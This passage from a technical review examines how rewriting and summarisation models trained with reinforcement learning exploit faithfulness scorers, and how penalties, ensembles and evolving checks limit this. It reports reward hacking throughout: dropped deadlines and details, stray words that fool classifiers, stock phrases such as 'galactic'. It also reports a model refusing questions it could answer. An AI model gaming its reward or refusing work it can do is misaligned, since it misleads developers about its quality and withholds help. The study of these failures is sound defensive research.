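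The summaries became about a fifth shorter at α = 0.1. To see why, the group examined 60 summaries from the α = 0.2 run whose classifier verdict had changed during training, mostly from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a time, place or cause. In one case, it kept the arrest of two people but dropped that they were suspected of manslaughter. In another 13, it had replaced a detail with a broader description.

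One-way entailment rewards these changes. They suited the summarisation task, where raters found the new summaries more concise and more likely to cover what mattered, but the same kind of change would remove the deadline from the tenants' notice.

The summaries also reused more of the article's words. Roit and colleagues conclude that the models did not resort to copying, which seems fair because the measure of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 tokens. The extra overlap probably explains little of the 29-point gain in faithfulness. Ladhak and colleagues used different data, but on their curve for news headlines, going from 69 to 75 per cent coverage adds only about three points.

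With the settings of the α = 0.2 run, the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept their summaries at roughly the original length, but the model with 220 million parameters shortened its summaries to half the length of the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a small starting model restrains training only weakly, because it gives poor summaries too high a probability to penalise them properly.

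### What a KL penalty can catch

A KL penalty lowers the reward for text that the starting model would rarely have written for that source. This makes it useful against degenerate text but much less useful against drift in meaning, which it does not measure.

Suppose the starting model gives the reversed Python rewrite one time in ten. If training makes the model write it every time, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. If training instead makes the model always write a nonsense string that had a one-in-a-million probability, the divergence is about 13.8. At α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 for the reversal and 1.38 for the nonsense. The penalty for a common mistake is therefore small, and a faithful rewrite that the starting model seldom produces is penalised more than a reversal that it often produces.

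In the summarisation experiment, the version with the weaker penalty did better on every human measure, though by less than a point on comprehensibility. The two versions also differed in temperature, which confounds the comparison, but the group varied the two settings separately as well. Lowering α raised entailment, shortened the summaries and increased their overlap with the article. The penalty therefore limited both the improvement and the side effects, much like the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues found acted like early stopping.

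Choosing by ROUGE, an automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary, would have led to the wrong version. ROUGE fell from 45.3 to 41.8 at α = 0.1 but only to 44.8 at α = 0.2. Raters found just 23.6 per cent of the reference summaries supported by their articles, so moving away from the references did not make the summaries worse.

### Requiring both directions

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a paraphraser to find rewordings that a text classifier gets wrong, so that they could add them to the classifier's training data. They wanted a stricter check than BERTScore, which gives "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" a high similarity. Their measure, mutual implication, averages the two directions:

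MI = (P(x entails y) + P(y entails x)) / 2

It has a weight of 0.5 in the reward, and the drop in the classifier's confidence in the true label has the other 0.5. After training, any paraphrase whose mutual implication is below 50 per cent is discarded.

Averaging the two entailment probabilities loses part of the benefit of testing both directions. If a paraphraser shortens "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" to "The acting is superb", an accurate entailment model might give 0.99 in one direction and 0.02 in the other. The average is 0.505, so a rewrite that omits the reviewer's complaint passes the filter. During training, the omission lowers the reward by about 0.25, which the paraphraser can recover by cutting the classifier's confidence by half. Kassem and Saad match the length of the output to the source, which limits plain deletion, but using the lower of the two probabilities,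 here 0.02, would penalise it directly.

Adding the paraphrases to the training data raised accuracy on the ordinary test sets in 19 of 23 combinations of classifier and dataset, usually by less than 1.5 points. This suggests that most of the labels were still correct. It is weaker evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning, because a review's label can still be correct after half its content is lost.

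#### A classifier that the optimiser satisfied too well

An entailment classifier run in both directions can still make mistakes that an optimiser exploits. Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger (2022), in *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation*, built a paraphraser that can be told to make the rewrite equivalent to the source, more general, or more specific. They ran an entailment classifier in both directions and used the two results to decide how the rewrite related to the source.

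Before reinforcement learning, the classifier found the requested relation in 65.5 per cent of the paraphrases. Rewarding the model only for matching the requested relation, as judged by the classifier, raised the figure to 96.8 per cent. But on reference paraphrases whose relations people had labelled, the classifier agreed with the labels only 81.6 per cent of the time. The model's output scored 15 points higher than correct examples, a strong sign that the model had learned to suit the classifier.

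When asked for a more general version of a sentence about a shirtless man escorting a horse that pulls a carriage, the model wrote "a shirtless man escorts it." The source entails this, so the classifier was right. The fault lies in the reward, which doesn't limit how much information a general version may lose. For more specific versions, models learned to add stray words, which counted as extra information even though they didn't make the description more precise. For example, a man walking through a wooded area became "a desert man," and four girls "play outside with mexico."

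Adding rewards for similarity and for varied wording lowered the classifier's figure only to 93.6 per cent. Sancheti and colleagues then added a second classifier, which predicts the relation from the rewrite without the source. The relation should not be predictable this way. If it is, the rewrite probably contains a giveaway such as "with mexico", and the reward falls by the probability that the second classifier assigns to the requested relation. They kept retraining this classifier on new output so that it could keep up with changes in the model's rewrites.

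The figure dropped to 68.6 per cent, and the stray words became less common. In a blind check of 25 outputs per model, the researchers found the requested relation in 16 (64 per cent), against 12 (48 per cent) for the model before reinforcement learning. With so few outputs, this is weak evidence of improvement. They did not check the version that scored 96.8 per cent, so its true accuracy is unknown.

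The group also tested how much ignoring direction harms classifiers trained on paraphrases. They trained entailment classifiers on an existing dataset plus paraphrases of it, giving each paraphrase the label of its original. On 218 difficult examples, where a paraphrase had changed the correct label, a classifier trained without paraphrases was right 83.0 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 69.7 per cent with added paraphrases from a model that ignored direction, but only to 78.0 per cent with those from a model asked for equivalence.

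### Key points

A long document may contain hundreds of claims, so a single entailment probability for the whole document gives little idea of what went wrong in the rewrite. A key-point measure starts with a list of the source's main claims, which a language model usually extracts. Recall is the share of these claims that the rewrite still contains, and contradiction is the share that conflict with it.

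For the tenants' notice, the key points might be the duty to return both keys, the recipient and the deadline. Leaving out the deadline reduces recall to two thirds, and changing "must" to "must not" contradicts the first point. Adding a demand for the parking permit neither lowers recall nor contradicts a point. Key-point scores therefore detect omissions but miss inventions, the reverse of one-way entailment. They also depend on how detailed the list is. If it records only that the notice concerns returning keys, a rewrite can change "must" to "may" without lowering the score.

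In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used both measures in a system that rewrites web pages so that search engines built on language models quote them more. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on three rewards: how prominently the search engine used the rewritten page, how well the page followed a set of style rules, and how well it kept the original's key points.

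Before adding the three rewards, they standardised each one within the group of candidates. This keeps any one reward from dominating because of its units, but it also limits the penalty for losing the meaning. In a group of eight, no candidate can fall more than √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations below the mean, however badly it misrepresents the page. Very high scores for prominence and style can offset that penalty. When all eight candidates are faithful, standardising turns trivial differences in recall into large differences in reward.

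Removing the key-point reward, which was meant to keep pages faithful, lowered the overall prominence score slightly, from 38.5 to 37.8. Wu and colleagues do not report whether it also made the pages less faithful. They did check the search engine's answers. With Gemini, these covered 40.3 per cent of the expected key points both before and after the small model rewrote a page, and the rate of contradictions rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per cent. These figures are reassuring about the answers, but an answer draws on several pages and can remain correct when one of them has changed.

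### Encoders trained to keep meaning

An encoder trained on which words occur near one another will tend to place "good" and "bad" close together, because they appear in the same contexts. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) tried to avoid this by building an encoder from classifiers. A sentiment classifier has to separate "good" from "bad", so its internal representation should keep them apart. They averaged the representations of seven small classifiers, trained on tasks that included sentiment, emotion and entailment, and compared sentences by cosine similarity.

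The new encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity score of 0.63, while the Universal Sentence Encoder gives them 0.90. For "so good" and "so tasty", the new encoder gives 0.95 and the Universal Sentence Encoder gives 0.89.

They then used each encoder to enforce the similarity limit in TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program that Morris and colleagues had re-evaluated. Five people judged 100 of the successful rewrites for each combination. The table gives the share that kept the meaning, calculated from the reported success rates.

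| Texts | New encoder | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 45% | 27% | 29% |
| Hateful tweets | 70% | 39% | 57% |
| Film reviews | 69% | 43% | 42% |
| Yelp business reviews | 42% | 8% | 8% |

The new encoder did better everywhere, and much better on the Yelp reviews, but 30 to 58 per cent of the rewrites it accepted changed the meaning. Herel and colleagues call the drop from apparent to real success with their encoder minimal, which doesn't fit these figures. The judging may even have been lenient, because Herel and colleagues asked whether the sentences had "similar meaning", the wording that Morris and colleagues had warned against.

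Results with the stricter version of TextFooler are more encouraging. On film reviews, its success rate rose from 0.3 per cent with the Universal Sentence Encoder to 12.6 per cent with the new encoder, and people accepted about 94 per cent of those successes. This supports the suspicion that a very high threshold on a poor metric rejects many good rewrites along with the bad ones.

The gains may not carry over to other kinds of error. The group tried more than 40 classifiers and chose seven by their performance on 400 pairs from Morris and colleagues, which contain the same kind of word swaps as the test. An encoder built this way learns the distinctions in its labels, and a sentiment label does not depend on whether a tenant must return one key or two. The classifiers use fastText, which in its basic form averages the vectors of the words in a sentence, ignoring their order. Truong and colleagues'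 encoder, trained on negation, has a similar limit because it learned to ignore hedges.

### Language-model judges

A judge has the advantage that a developer can describe the intended change to it, which probably helped Pauli and colleagues' judge agree with people. A judge can also compare two questions without turning them into statements. In *Hallucination-R1*, the judge that gated the reward accepted only slightly more of the final paraphrases than people did. Few measures have come this close to human opinion after a model has trained against them.

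Judges can still be exploited. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites two studies in which models trained against judges that had no reference answer learned to produce the answers those judges wrongly accepted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an edit with no real content that scored well without breaking any rule.

Wrong rejections also do harm. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a trained model refused questions it could answer correctly, because the judge had rejected correct answers of that kind. In rewriting, a judge that rejects faithful but freely worded restatements would push the rewriter towards the source's wording, and the developer might see only a high approval rate and more near-copies.

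Developers can probably measure faithfulness better with narrow questions than by asking whether two texts mean the same thing. They can check separately whether the rewrite leaves anything out, adds anything, or changes who must do what. Mu's comparison of judges gives some support for breaking a judgement into steps, though one scorer with several criteria did badly. Nobody seems to have tested whether narrow questions are harder to exploit when a rewriter is optimised against them.

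### Ensembles

If one scorer can be fooled, a natural response is to use several. Suppose m scorers have errors of equal variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

With four scorers and ρ = 0, the variance of the average error is 0.25σ². With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.625σ², and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Optimisation makes the error worse than the formula suggests, because it favours texts that the scorers get wrong together.

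Eisenstein and colleagues reported this pattern for reward models in 2023. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because the members shared some of their errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which recounts that work, adds that ensembles help most when the members already differed before they were trained to score. It also notes that disagreement can reveal an error made by one member, but not one that all the members make.

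*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble during training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. Several language models evaluated each solution, and their combined verdict was the reward. The ensemble gave a smoother reward curve than a single evaluator, but with both, accuracy improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model had found solutions that all the evaluators in the ensemble rated highly.

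Taking the lowest of several scores doesn't always help either. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, it did worse than using one proxy. But adding BERTScore to BLEURT did stop the hotel reviews, probably because they scored poorly on one of the two metrics.

For rewriting, having members that measure different things matters more than having many members. Five classifiers that test only whether the original entails the rewrite would all correctly accept a notice that had lost its deadline, because the full notice entails the shortened one. A pair that tests entailment in both directions would reject it. A third check that compares names and numbers could catch details that an entailment classifier accepts because of what it learned in training, as happened with the ambassador.

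### Revising the penalties during training

A developer can also add penalties as exploits appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this for models that write counselling replies and short stories. The main reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences. The full reward was

r = r_preference − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that the response triggers)

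Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 groups, together with their scores. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to favour and describes any it finds in at least two groups. A further check discards descriptions that duplicate an existing penalty. A smaller language model then tests every new response against the full list of penalties. A penalty is removed once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

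For each task and method, the group trained one 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and measured quality with outside benchmarks that were not part of the reward.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
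| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The model trained without penalties had the higher reward and the lower quality on both the counselling benchmark (scored from 1 to 6) and the story benchmark (scored from 0 to 100). About 60 per cent of its counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

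The benchmarks also rely on a language-model judge, and at first the group used the same model to judge the replies and write the penalties. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found an equal or larger advantage. No people rated the results. The group's only baseline was the reward model by itself, so a fixed list of penalties or a simple length penalty might have achieved part of the gain.

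Several of the 20 counselling penalties describe nearly the same fault, explaining at length why an exercise works. A reply can therefore be penalised several times for this one habit, despite the check for duplicates.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs that showed the discovered faults to its original 30,000 and retraining it. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and a new model trained against it went through the same rise and decline, mostly with different faults. This is good evidence that fixing known exploits does not make a scorer safe to optimise.

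Most of the extra work is in testing every response. At 512 responses a step, 200 steps require about 102,000 calls to the smaller model, compared with 40 rounds of writing penalties. The group ran the penalty writer in the background to avoid delaying training, but does not report the total overhead. The method also reacts to a fault only after it is common enough to appear in a small sample.

No one has yet reported using it to keep rewrites faithful. The penalty writer would need each source alongside its rewrite. It would probably detect a stock phrase such as "with mexico" quickly, but take longer to detect that a rewriter had begun to drop deadlines, because each omission would look different.

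### Testing a penalty

Without training a system, a developer can score a set of faithful rewrites by people to see how high good work scores. If a trained system later scores well above that, as Sancheti and colleagues' paraphraser did, the developer should suspect that it is exploiting the scorer. A second set should contain rewrites with omissions, additions, reversals and weakened obligations. Each type of error should appear both in wording close to the source and in wording far from it, so that the scorer cannot do well just by measuring shared words.

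The sets should come from more than one author, because a scorer can work on one writer's texts and fail on another's, as Frias's combination of cosine similarity and word overlap did.

The next step is to train the rewriter with and without the penalty and compare the two versions on a metric that wasn't used in training or checkpoint selection. This metric should work differently from the penalty, since similar metrics tend to share mistakes. For an entailment penalty, a question-answering metric like the one Roit and colleagues used is a better choice than another entailment metric. The comparison should also report pass scores and how much the rewrites copy from the source, because a penalty can make rewrites look more faithful just by keeping them closer to the source.

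Human raters are needed to judge what the metrics can't measure. They should see the source and rewrite side by side, know which change the task called for, and judge whether the rest of the meaning survived, without knowing which version of the rewriter was used. The sample should include some rewrites that the penalty's scorer accepted, because they contain the most important errors. If 80 per cent of 100 rewrites are acceptable, the margin of error is about eight points either way. With 300 rewrites it is still between four and five points, so a small study can detect a large decline but not a modest improvement.

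These tests have to be run at several stages of optimisation. Suppose the penalty's own score is 70 per cent at the start, 80 per cent halfway and 95 per cent at the end, while raters accept 60, 68 and 61 per cent of the rewrites. By the halfway point, the score has risen by ten points and acceptance by eight, so most of the gain is real. By the end, acceptance is only one point higher than at the start, and a developer who skipped the halfway test would think the penalty had achieved almost nothing. With all three results, the developer can see that the penalty worked for the first half of training and can keep the halfway model.
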